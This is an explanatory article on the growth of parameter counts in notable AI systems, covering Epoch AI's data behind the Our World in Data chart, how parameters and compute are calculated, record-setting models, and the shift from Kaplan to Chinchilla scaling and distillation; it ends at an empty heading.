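# Parameter counts of notable AI systems over time: the Our World in Data chart and Epoch AI's data

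## What a parameter is and how the chart is made

Our World in Data, a website that publishes charts and articles on global problems, plots the number of parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems from 1950 onward. Parameters are the values a model learns in training, and their number is a common measure of its size. The figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models. The earliest point is Theseus, a robotic mouse that Claude Shannon built in 1950 to find its way through a maze. It had 40 parameters, according to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025). GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion.

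For a long time, models with more parameters were usually more capable. Parameter count is now a weaker indicator of capability because developers train models on far more data per parameter and most large models use only a small part of their parameters at a time. Leading companies have also stopped publishing their models' sizes.

### Parameters, tokens and training compute

A neural network consists of layers of small processing units called neurons. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, sums the results and adds one more number, a bias. The weights and biases are the parameters. A layer with three inputs and two neurons has six weights and two biases, for a total of eight parameters.

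A program sets these values automatically during training. It compares the model's output with the right answer (for a language model, the next piece of text), shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times. Our World in Data, in *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems*, likens parameters to knobs. Developers choose the architecture, meaning how many layers there are, how wide they are and how they connect. Those choices fix the parameter count before training starts, so an outsider can often work it out from a published description.

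Theseus stored its route in relay circuits that were either on or off, so its 40 "parameters" differ in kind from the weights of a neural network. The left edge of the chart is therefore only loosely comparable with the rest.

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Our World in Data estimates that three English words make about four tokens. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) report in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that they trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, or roughly 225 billion words.

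Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put it at about six operations per parameter per token. Running a token through the model takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to change the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again. So:

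training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For GPT-3 that gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Any two of the three quantities roughly determine the third, at least in a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

GPT-3 has more than four billion times as many parameters as Theseus, so an ordinary axis cannot usefully show both. If GPT-3's point were one metre above the baseline, the point for a model with a million parameters would be about six thousandths of a millimetre above it. The chart needs a logarithmic axis, on which each equal step upward multiplies the count by ten (one order of magnitude). Growth at a constant rate appears as a straight line on this axis, and a count that doubles every year rises 0.3 steps a year. But large errors look small, because a count that is wrong by a factor of three is only about half a step from its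 correct position.

### Counting GPT-3

GPT-3 is a Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It represents each token as a list of 12,288 numbers (the model's width) and passes that list through 96 layers, each of which has two parts.

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. It needs four square tables of weights, each 12,288 by 12,288, which makes 4 × width² parameters. The feed-forward part then works on each token separately. It stretches the list to four times its width and shrinks it back, using two tables of width × 4 × width, which makes 8 × width². A layer therefore has about 12 × width² parameters, and the whole stack has

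12 × layers × width² = 12 × 96 × 12,288² ≈ 173.9 billion.

This formula, from Kaplan and colleagues, leaves out biases, other small terms and the embeddings, which are the tables that turn input tokens into lists of numbers. GPT-3 has one such list for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary and one for each of the 2,048 positions in its input.

| Part of GPT-3 | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
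| Attention | 96 × 4 × 12,288² | 58.0 billion |
| Feed-forward | 96 × 8 × 12,288² | 116.0 billion |
| Word embeddings | 50,257 × 12,288 | 0.62 billion |
| Position embeddings | 2,048 × 12,288 | 0.03 billion |
| Total | | about 174.6 billion |

Brown and colleagues report 175 billion parameters for GPT-3. Doubling a model's width quadruples the parameter count because width is squared in the formula, while doubling the number of layers only doubles the count.

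Embeddings make up less than 1% of the parameters in a model this large, so it hardly matters whether they are counted. But they make up nearly a third of the smallest of the eight models that Brown and colleagues trained, which has 125 million parameters. Kaplan and colleagues excluded embeddings because the relation between size and performance was cleaner without them, so "model size" in their paper differs slightly from the quantity on the chart.

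The blog post *How does GPT-3 spend its 175B parameters* repeats this calculation for all eight models and gets within about 1% of the published total for every one except GPT-3 XL. For that model, the published number of attention heads (the parallel units that make up the attention part) implies a larger model than the published total. Using 16 heads instead of 24, as a commenter on the post suggests, makes the numbers agree, so the paper's table probably has a misprint.

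### From a paper to a point on the chart

Epoch AI's staff follow news coverage, laboratory releases and benchmark results, and run an automated web search each week. Prominent models usually enter the database within days of release, but obscure ones can take months.

To be included in Epoch AI's data, a model must be reliably documented, have a component that learns, and have been trained. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* illustrates the last condition with two early works on neural learning. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning machines, qualifies even though it has no paper of its own, while a treatise on the theory of such systems is excluded because it describes no trained model.

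Epoch AI then marks a model as notable if it meets at least one further criterion:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
- more than a million monthly users;
- state-of-the-art performance, normally on a recognised benchmark;
- comparable historical significance;
- comparable notability on some other ground, at the discretion of Epoch AI's staff.

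The cost threshold for notability rises with the record training cost, so a budget that made a model notable a few years ago may not do so today. Citations take years to build up, so new models mostly have to qualify some other way.

Epoch AI's data page still gives the citation threshold as 1,000. The current figure is almost certainly the 5,000 in the documentation, since the data page refers readers there for the criteria. The lower figure goes back at least to *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), and the data page's wording closely matches Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* from 2024. Epoch AI's *Changelog* has no entry for the change, so it is hard to say when the threshold went up.

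Epoch AI then finds the parameter count, using the developer's figure if one is reported. Otherwise, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains, staff look up the type and size of each layer, calculate its parameters and add up the totals, much as in the GPT-3 example. If the developer has released code, staff can load the model and count the parameters with software.

Epoch AI demonstrates the method on the first Transformer, from the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*, and gets 210 million parameters against a reported 213 million. The figures agree partly by luck, because two errors in the calculation nearly cancel out. First, it uses an input of 64 numbers for each attention head, although a token in this model is a list of 1,024. With 1,024, Epoch AI's own formula gives about 4.2 million parameters per attention block instead of 1.2 million, and the total rises to nearly 270 million. Second,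 the calculation counts three separate vocabulary tables, although the model shares a single one. Correcting both errors gives about 207 million. The method is sound, but a summed count depends on details that are easy to get wrong, such as which parts of a model share their weights.

Each record also has a confidence label, which Epoch AI defines as a 90% interval. "Confident" means that the true value is probably within a factor of 3 of the recorded one. The factor is 10 for "Likely" and about 31 for "Speculative". A speculative entry of 100 billion parameters could mean anything from about 3 billion to 3 trillion.

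These labels are easy to misread on a chart of parameters because each one covers training compute, parameters and dataset size, and describes the least certain of the three, usually compute. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, whose developers trained it for a week on one graphics processor but did not report the numerical precision. That missing detail could change the compute estimate fourfold, which can move the record into "Likely" even if its parameter count is exact.

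Finally, Our World in Data downloads the database, processes it and plots the notable models. Its general processing notes mention steps such as standardising country names and converting units. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* describes only one step specific to this dataset, which sorts models by whether the developer reported the training compute or Epoch AI estimated it. Epoch AI's record for a model is therefore the first place to check a doubtful parameter count.

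### What the database contains and what it lacks

The dataset held 139 systems in 2021, and Villalobos and colleagues had 238 in 2022. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* listed over 3,000 in September 2025, and Epoch AI's *Records* listed 3,731 by November 2026.

Much of that growth comes from a wider scope. The 238 were all notable models, whereas the 3,731 include every model that Epoch AI has recorded for any purpose. In July 2025 Epoch AI extended its documentation from notable models to the whole collection. It is better to compare the 238 with the 1,128 models that Epoch AI marked as notable in November 2026, though even that comparison is rough because the citation rule was looser in 2022.

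Of the 3,731 models, 2,377 (64%) have a parameter count and 1,429 (38%) have a figure for training compute. Parameter counts are easier to find because a description of the architecture is enough to calculate them, while compute also depends on how long and on what data the developer trained the model. The parameter chart leaves out notable models whose size is unknown, so it has fewer than 1,128 points.

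Coverage is also uneven over time. In June 2026, Epoch AI counted 215 models in the database from before 2010 and 3,306 from after. The early entries come from textbooks and reviews rather than a systematic search, so they are the systems that later writers thought worth remembering. Coverage is most thorough for language and vision models since 2018, and probably patchier for more specialised fields such as audio generation. Villalobos and colleagues, who had 80% of their data points from after 2010, judged that their data was reliable only for the most recent decade.

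Developers often release a model in several sizes. Epoch AI prefers to enter the version that took the most compute to train, and adds others only if they are notable themselves. The GPT-3 paper describes eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, and under this rule Epoch AI would choose the largest. Epoch AI explained in its 2024 guide that it excludes smaller versions to keep one architecture from weighing too heavily in the statistics. This is sensible, but it tilts the chart towards the biggest models that developers chose to build, which may be much larger than the ones most people use.

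### How the chart changed in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the chart's web address led to Our World in Data's "Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems", a page that covered only parameter counts. By 2 December the same address led to a combined chart, "Notable AI models", where readers choose between training computation, parameters and training data, and separately choose what the colours of the points represent. Our World in Data's archived copy shows that the address of the site's older training data chart also led to the combined chart by the end of November.

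Readers can still view and download the parameter counts by selecting that metric. The April and December pages both list 12 March 2025 as the date of the last update, although Our World in Data retrieved the data behind them on 7 March 2026 and 26 November 2026. The retrieval date better indicates how recent the points are.

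## How fast model sizes grew and which models set the records

The largest published parameter count rose from 40 in 1950 to 2.8 trillion in 2026, with a burst of growth between 2018 and 2021. OpenAI's GPT-1, from June 2018, has 117 million parameters. Google's Switch Transformer, from January 2021, has 1.6 trillion, nearly 14,000 times as many. Apart from a few doubtful claims, the record less than doubled over the next five and a half years.

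### From Theseus to Kimi K3

The table marks as sparse the mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

| Date | Model | Purpose | Parameters | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Theseus | Solving a maze | 40 | Relay circuits |
| 1987 | NETtalk | Pronouncing English text | 18,629 | Dense |
| 1998 | LeNet-5 | Reading handwritten digits | 60,000 | Dense |
| 2012 | AlexNet | Recognising objects in photographs | 60 million | Dense |
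| June 2018 | GPT-1 (OpenAI) | Language | 117 million | Dense |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Language | 1.5 billion | Dense |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Language | 175 billion | Dense |
| January 2021 | Switch Transformer (Google) | Language | 1.6 trillion | Sparse |
| April 2022 | PaLM (Google) | Language | 540 billion | Dense |
| April 2026 | V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | Language | 1.6 trillion | Sparse |
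| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Language and images | 2.8 trillion | Sparse |

Not all of these landmark models were the largest of their day. PaLM, for example, is a third the size of Switch Transformer, but it was larger than any earlier dense language model.

GPT-3 is the clearest break in the sequence. Villalobos and colleagues found that it was ten times the size of the largest earlier language model, Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG, which had come out only three months before. Language models in their data made about four jumps of that size in seventy years, only two of them after 2010. The comparison with Turing-NLG applies only to dense models, because Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google had described a sparse model with up to 137 billion parameters in 2017.

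Trillion-parameter models became common only much later. DeepSeek launched its first trillion-parameter model, V4, in late April 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*). The larger version, V4-Pro, matched the parameter count Switch Transformer had reached five years earlier.

Kimi K3 followed on 16 July. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) ranks it as the largest open model, while Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) says only that it is among the largest. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 came close in August with 2.4 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches next-gen Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026).

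### Growth rates

Villalobos and colleagues fitted straight lines to model sizes on a logarithmic scale. Across the 109 models from 1952 to 2018, size grew by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, doubling about every 40 months. Growth rose to 0.9 orders of magnitude a year across the 129 models from 2018 to 2022, with size doubling about every four months.

The later trend fits the data much less closely than the earlier one. Publication date accounts for only 31% of the variation in the logarithm of size (R² = 0.31), against 62% in the earlier period. The models also fall into two clusters. The 102 models below 20 billion parameters grew by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, doubling every eight months, while the 27 models above 70 billion showed no trend. The steep overall slope therefore comes partly from a group of very large models that appeared in 2020. Villalobos and colleagues warned that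 splitting so small a sample risks overfitting, but later growth was closer to the flat trend of the upper cluster than to the overall trend. If the overall trend of 0.9 orders of magnitude a year had continued, a typical notable model in 2026 would have roughly 500 trillion parameters, more than 150 times as many as Kimi K3.

Our World in Data estimated in January 2025 that parameter counts had doubled about once a year since 2010, which is 0.3 orders of magnitude a year. That is three times the slope for 1952 to 2018 and a third of the slope for 2018 to 2022. The figures are compatible, though, because the longer period averages over slow and fast years. Suppose that sizes grew at the old rate until mid-2018, at the fast rate until mid-2022, and then not at all until the start of 2025:

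(8.5 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.9 + 2.5 × 0) ÷ 15 ≈ 0.3 orders of magnitude a year

This reconciliation is rough because a fitted line is not a simple average of its parts and the zero for the last years is an assumption. But it shows how much the choice of period matters. The doubling time is four months for 2018 to 2022 and a year for 2010 to 2024.

The measured growth rate also depends on the sample. Villalobos and colleagues included only the largest model from each paper, a stricter rule than Epoch AI's current one. Epoch AI's data also has many more recent models, including smaller ones that lower the trend. All these rates describe notable models in general, but the record depends on a single model, so it can stay the same while the average rises.

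The trends for parameters, data and compute can check one another, because growth in compute should be the product of growth in parameters and growth in data. Our World in Data found that training data doubled every nine to ten months, which is growth of about 2.4 times a year:

2 (parameters) × 2.4 (data) ≈ 4.8 times a year (compute)

Our World in Data estimates that compute doubles about every six months, which is fourfold growth a year. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated 4.4-fold growth a year. These figures agree well, given that they come from different subsets of the models. Multiplying growth in parameters by growth in data may slightly overstate growth in compute, because Epoch AI counts all of a sparse model's parameters as its size but uses only the active ones to estimate compute. On these numbers, slightly more of the growth in compute since 2010 went into data than into model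 size.

The record itself has grown far more slowly since 2021. Kimi K3 has 1.75 times as many parameters as Switch Transformer, and 5.5 years separate them:

1.75^(1/5.5) ≈ 1.11

That is growth of about 11% a year, or a doubling in nearly seven years. The market research firm Omdia got an even lower figure shortly before Kimi K3 came out. Its *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026) says frontier models have grown around 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021.

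The leading models probably shrank for part of that time. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimated that the largest had around 400 billion parameters after Meta released the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in 2024, although this estimate relies partly on a guess about the size of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Model sizes stopped growing in 2021, probably initially because developers began to devote more of their compute to training data. Omdia analyst Alexander Harrowell attributes much of the slowdown to AI agents, which depend less on size because they get some of their performance from using tools. That may be true of recent models, but it doesn't explain why growth stopped before agents were in wide use.

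### The gap between 20 and 70 billion parameters

Between 2020 and 2022, developers published many language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and a fair number with more than 70 billion, but very few in between. Derek Jones pointed this out in 2021, and Villalobos and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the gap. They simulated 10,000 datasets in which model sizes followed a steady exponential trend with random scatter, and measured the widest gap in each. The probability of a gap as wide as the real one was around 1 in 100,000.

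For language models alone, however, the probability was about 1 in 50. This number is more relevant because nearly all the models above the gap are language models. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because Jones had noticed the gap before anyone tested it.

Taking only the largest model from each paper made the gap look emptier than it was, because it excluded a 62-billion-parameter PaLM and a 39-billion-parameter HyperCLOVA, a Korean language model. A 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model was also missing because it did not meet the notability criteria. But these exclusions do not explain why so few developers chose a size in that range for their largest model.

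Villalobos and colleagues favoured two explanations:

- **Hardware.** A graphics processor of the time had 32 to 80 gigabytes of memory, enough to train a model with one or two billion parameters. A single machine with 8 or 16 processors could handle about 20 billion. Anything larger had to run across several machines with slower connections between them, which took a lot of extra engineering. Once a team had paid that fixed cost, it made sense to build something much larger than 20 billion.
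- **Competition with GPT-3.** A developer who wanted to beat GPT-3 at generating text usually needed a model of similar size. Developers with other aims, such as a model for Arabic or a test of a new training method, had no reason to go anywhere near it.

Both explanations for the gap have problems. The developers whom Villalobos and colleagues contacted did not mention the hardware threshold as a major factor in choosing a model's size. If competition caused the gap, a gap should follow every big jump in size, but none followed the tenfold jump of Word2Vec, an earlier language system. Villalobos and colleagues thought the evidence for competition was stronger, because most models above the gap were notable for state-of-the-art text generation and most models below it were notable for something else. They were not confident that competition explained the whole gap.

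They also expected the gap to disappear within a couple of years, and it did. By 2022 it had already narrowed from an order of magnitude to about half of one. In 2023, the largest model in Meta's first Llama paper had 65 billion parameters, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon with 40 billion. Developers still build models in this range. *LLM Timeline*, a list of model releases, includes a 27-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek in December 2025 and AI21's 52-billion-parameter Jamba2 in January 2026. We can't tell from the gap's disappearance which explanation was right, because processors gained memory in the same years that developers found ways to compete with GPT-3 without matching its size.

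### Doubtful records

In January 2025 the highest parameter count in Epoch AI's data was 1.6 trillion, which Our World in Data attributed to a model called QMoE. But QMoE is a compression method, which Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh published in 2023 and demonstrated on the largest Switch Transformer. They shrank that model from 3.2 terabytes to less than 160 gigabytes by storing each parameter in less than one bit on average, which reduced the parameters' precision but not their number. The record therefore belonged to Switch Transformer, which Google had trained years earlier. QMoE probably ranked first only because of rounding, since Switch Transformer's exact count is 1.571 trillion.

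That maximum excludes some models with much larger parameter counts. In October 2021, Alibaba researchers described M6-10T, which has ten trillion parameters, more than three times as many as Kimi K3. They trained it in under ten days on 512 graphics processors. To make this possible, they first had the layers share one set of parameters, so the model had far fewer than ten trillion separate values for part of its training. They later gave each layer its own copy to train further. Villalobos and colleagues cite M6-10T, but the largest models in their analysis have about two trillion parameters, so they apparently left it out of their trends.

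BaGuaLu (2022) is a system for training models on a Chinese supercomputer. Its developers ran a model with 14.5 trillion parameters and reported that the system could handle 174 trillion. They were measuring the machine's speed and did not produce a finished model, so BaGuaLu does not meet Epoch AI's requirement that a model be trained. M6-10T is harder to classify because it did go through some training. If it counts, the record has not grown since 2021.

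According to ITBear's *Grok 5延迟发布，马斯克押注6万亿参数与规模定律* (2026), Elon Musk said in November 2025 that Grok 5, from his company xAI, would have six trillion parameters, twice as many as either Grok 3 or Grok 4. That implies three trillion for each of the older models, slightly more than Kimi K3. In April 2026 he said that xAI was training one model with six trillion parameters and another with ten trillion. By early December xAI had not released Grok 5 or published its final size.

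The figure for Grok 4 is hard to reconcile with a later Tech Times report, *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026), which described a new Grok model with 1.5 trillion parameters as about three times the size of the one in production. That would put the production model at about half a trillion. xAI may have been running a smaller model than the original Grok 4, but outsiders cannot check. Accepting three trillion as the record would raise the growth rate only from 11% to 12% a year.

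### Comparing sizes across kinds of model

Word2Vec's parameter count is real but isn't directly comparable with those of other language models. The large version, which Villalobos and colleagues date to 2014, has around ten billion parameters, more than GPT-1 or GPT-2. But it is essentially one large embedding table, like the one at the input of GPT-3. A table with 1,000 numbers for each of ten million words would have ten billion parameters, and any given word would use only 1,000 of them. Looking up a row takes no arithmetic, so Epoch AI counts all of such a layer's parameters but assigns it zero compute. A comment on *Parameter count of ML systems through time* also objects to treating these tables as models with billions of parameters. Villalobos and colleagues treated Word2Vec as an outlier for this reason.

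The opposite happens with game-playing systems. AlphaZero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play chess, shogi and Go, has fewer parameters than AlexNet, but its training took almost 100,000 times as much compute. Most of AlexNet's parameters are in layers that use each weight once per image, while AlphaZero has mostly convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every point of the board. A Go board has 361 points, so each of these weights is used in 361 multiplications and 361 additions every time the network evaluates a position. AlphaZero also generated its own training data by playing millions of games against itself, and it evaluated many positions before each move.

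Model sizes began growing much faster around 2018, whereas earlier studies had found a similar acceleration in training compute around 2015. A shift in what the largest experiments worked on helps to explain the difference. They moved from images to games in the mid-2010s and then to language. Games used a lot of compute without needing many parameters, whereas language models have many parameters for the compute they use. Sizes therefore jumped when developers switched to language, even though compute had been rising all along.

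## Why smaller models trained on more data overtook larger ones

In 2020 researchers had good evidence that a language model's size was a guide to its ability. Two years later, a model beat its predecessor with a quarter of the parameters and about the same training compute. Developers now train models on far more data than would be optimal if training were the only expense, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

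### Why size was a guide to ability

Kaplan and colleagues trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and measured each one's loss, the error in predicting the next token. The lower the probability a model gives to the token that actually comes next, the higher its loss. With enough training data, loss fell steadily as size grew:

loss ∝ 1 / parameters^0.076

Each doubling of the parameter count lowered the loss by about 5%, while the shape of the model hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a similarly sized one with 48 narrower layers.

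Kaplan and colleagues also found that the best model size grew as compute^0.73 and the best amount of data only as compute^0.27. By that estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times as large on about 1.9 times as much data.

Developers mostly followed this advice. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists the largest dense models of the time. GPT-3, Jurassic-1, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG range from 175 billion to 530 billion parameters, but their developers trained all four on 270 to 300 billion tokens. Because the amount of training data barely varied, a chart of parameter counts from those years also roughly showed training compute.

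### Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split between size and data in three ways:

- They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. Loss was high for models that were too small or too large, with a clear minimum in between.
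- They fitted a formula to all the final losses.

The formula is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that a perfect model would still have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

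For a fixed compute budget, a larger N means a smaller D, so one term falls as the other rises. The best split is where shifting a little compute between them no longer helps. If α and β are about equal, N and D should each grow as the square root of compute. The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for model size, compared with 0.73 from Kaplan and colleagues. Ten times the compute should therefore go into a model about three times as large, trained on about three times as much data. The best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter.

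GPT-3 shows how much difference this makes. Its training compute was 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N, so compute is 6 × N × 20N = 120N²:

N = √(3.15 × 10²³ ÷ 120) ≈ 51 billion parameters

D = 20 × 51 billion ≈ 1 trillion tokens

OpenAI could have spent the compute it used for GPT-3 on a model less than a third of the size, trained on more than three times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 175 billion parameters would need around 3.7 trillion training tokens to make the best use of its compute. A dense model with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens and 220 times the compute used to train Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model.

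"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested the prediction by training a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute budget as Gopher. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher was trained on 300 billion.

| Test | Chinchilla (70 billion) | Gopher (280 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 65.1% | 54.4% |
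| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 82.3% | 71.6% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 77.4% | 74.5% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla also used a better training algorithm and a slightly different tokenizer, and it covers only one pair of large models. But the gaps are wide and in the direction expected from the smaller experiments.

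### Checks on the 20-to-1 ratio

Hoffmann and colleagues' third method contained a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published figure and refitted the formula. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the other two methods and Chinchilla itself. The fitting program had stopped too early, and Hoffmann and colleagues had also rounded the results too coarsely. The new fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, which makes the three methods more consistent.

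Under the corrected constants, GPT-3's limited size adds about 0.06 to its loss, and its limited data adds about 0.13, more than twice as much. In the 51-billion-parameter version, size and data add about 0.09 and 0.08 respectively, and their total is about 8% lower. These figures are only illustrative because the constants come from DeepMind's data, not OpenAI's.

Another problem is that the published parameter counts of Hoffmann and colleagues' models differ by up to 15% from what a standard formula gives for their architectures, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025). The best ratio stays near 20 training tokens per parameter whichever counts are used.

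Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace much of the disagreement between the two results to the embeddings that Kaplan and colleagues left out of their parameter counts. The omission matters most for small models, because one with about 10 million other parameters has roughly as many again in its embeddings. As models grow from that size, the count without embeddings rises proportionally faster than the total, so the best model size seems to grow faster with compute than it does. When Pearce and Song removed the embeddings from the Chinchilla formula and restricted it to the small models that Kaplan and colleagues had used, the exponent rose from about 0.5 to between 0.74 and 0.78, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues found.

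Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, approached the same question with over 900 training runs. They first imitated Kaplan and colleagues' setup and got an exponent of 0.84 on one of their two datasets. They then changed one thing at a time:

- Counting the compute used by the model's last layer brought the exponent down to 0.71.
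- Shortening the warm-up, the early phase in which the training steps gradually get larger, brought it to 0.60. The original warm-up was so long that small models needed extra data just to get through it.
- Tuning the training settings separately for each model size brought it to 0.50.

The first of these corrections overlaps with Pearce and Song's explanation, since the last layer is as large as the table of word embeddings. The other two suggest that counting was only part of the explanation. Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the schedule for shrinking the training steps towards the end of a run, but Porian and colleagues found that this made little difference.

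The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is a rule of thumb. The best ratio depends on the data, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite evidence that better data lowers it. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a 405-billion-parameter model trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, about 39 per parameter, as approximately compute-optimal.

### Training past the compute-optimal point

Chinchilla's ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A dense model needs about two operations per parameter for every token it processes or generates. A popular model may process trillions of tokens, so a smaller one can save more compute in use than its longer training adds.

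*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects users to process 2 trillion tokens with it. Using a 7-billion-parameter model instead saves 2 × 6 billion × 2 trillion = 2.4 × 10²² FLOP in use. Training the smaller model to the same quality takes about 0.7 × 10²² FLOP more, so the net saving is 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 17% of the total. The exact figure is doubtful because it relies on the constants from the faulty fit, but the direction of the effect does not depend on them.

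Training smaller models on more data works only if they keep improving as the data grows. To test this, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, the smallest of which had 150 million parameters and was trained on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling throughout, although more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters would predict.

Meta's Llama models show the change at full scale. Meta (2024) estimated the compute-optimal amount of data for an 8-billion-parameter model at about 200 billion tokens, but trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion and found it was still improving. The compute figures below are based on six operations per parameter per token. The Llama scores are for the base models, before any training to follow instructions, and come from Microsoft's catalogue page *Meta-Llama-3-8B*.

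| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 67.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 29 | 8.4 × 10²³ | 69.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 66.6% |
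| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 210 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 79.5% |

Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B appear at the same height on a parameter chart, but Llama 3 70B was trained on about 7.5 times as much data and scored ten points higher. Llama 3 8B is far below Llama 2 70B on the chart, but it used similar compute and scored within about three points of it. Meta also filtered the data better and included four times as much code, so these gains did not come only from more data.

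### Distillation and the shrinking of leading models

Developers can also improve a small model by training it to imitate a larger one, which is called distillation. In the simplest version, the large model writes text and the small model trains on it. If the developer can access the large model's internals, the small model can also learn to match the probabilities the large one gives to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the single token that appears in a text.

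In December 2024, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated that the leading models had shrunk. Their sizes were unpublished, so he inferred them from speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second for $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens a second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil modelled how fast and how cheaply a company could run scaled-down versions of GPT-4 on rented Nvidia H200 processors. He concluded that GPT-4o had roughly 200 billion parameters, about an eighth of GPT-4's size, which he took to be 1.8 trillion. He warned that the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

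Erdil's figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is even less certain. Anthropic served the model at about 60 tokens a second for $15 per million output tokens. With a very efficient setup, a company might just break even running the original GPT-4 at that speed and price. Anthropic presumably charged well above cost, so Erdil guessed that its model was much smaller than GPT-4, at around 400 billion parameters. Such estimates depend as much on a company's profit margin as on its model's size, and outsiders have to guess both.

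Erdil thought that both models were probably distilled from larger ones. He also attributed their smaller size to the shift from Kaplan's scaling law to Chinchilla's and to the surge in demand after ChatGPT. Reasoning models gave developers another reason to keep models small, because a model that writes ten tokens of hidden reasoning for every token the user sees has to be fast. Developers had also begun using compute to generate training data, which raises the cost of training without making the model larger.

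Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking, since some of these causes could work only once and better hardware makes large models cheaper to run. He gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, would have more parameters than GPT-4. Outsiders can't check that forecast without published sizes. Open-weight models grew again, from Llama 3.1's 405 billion parameters in 2024 to Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion in 2026, although Kimi K3 is sparse. Erdil also gave a 60% chance that leading models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that next generation came out. That period has not ended, but Kimi K3 is only about 1.6 times the size he gave for GPT-4.

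### Capability per parameter

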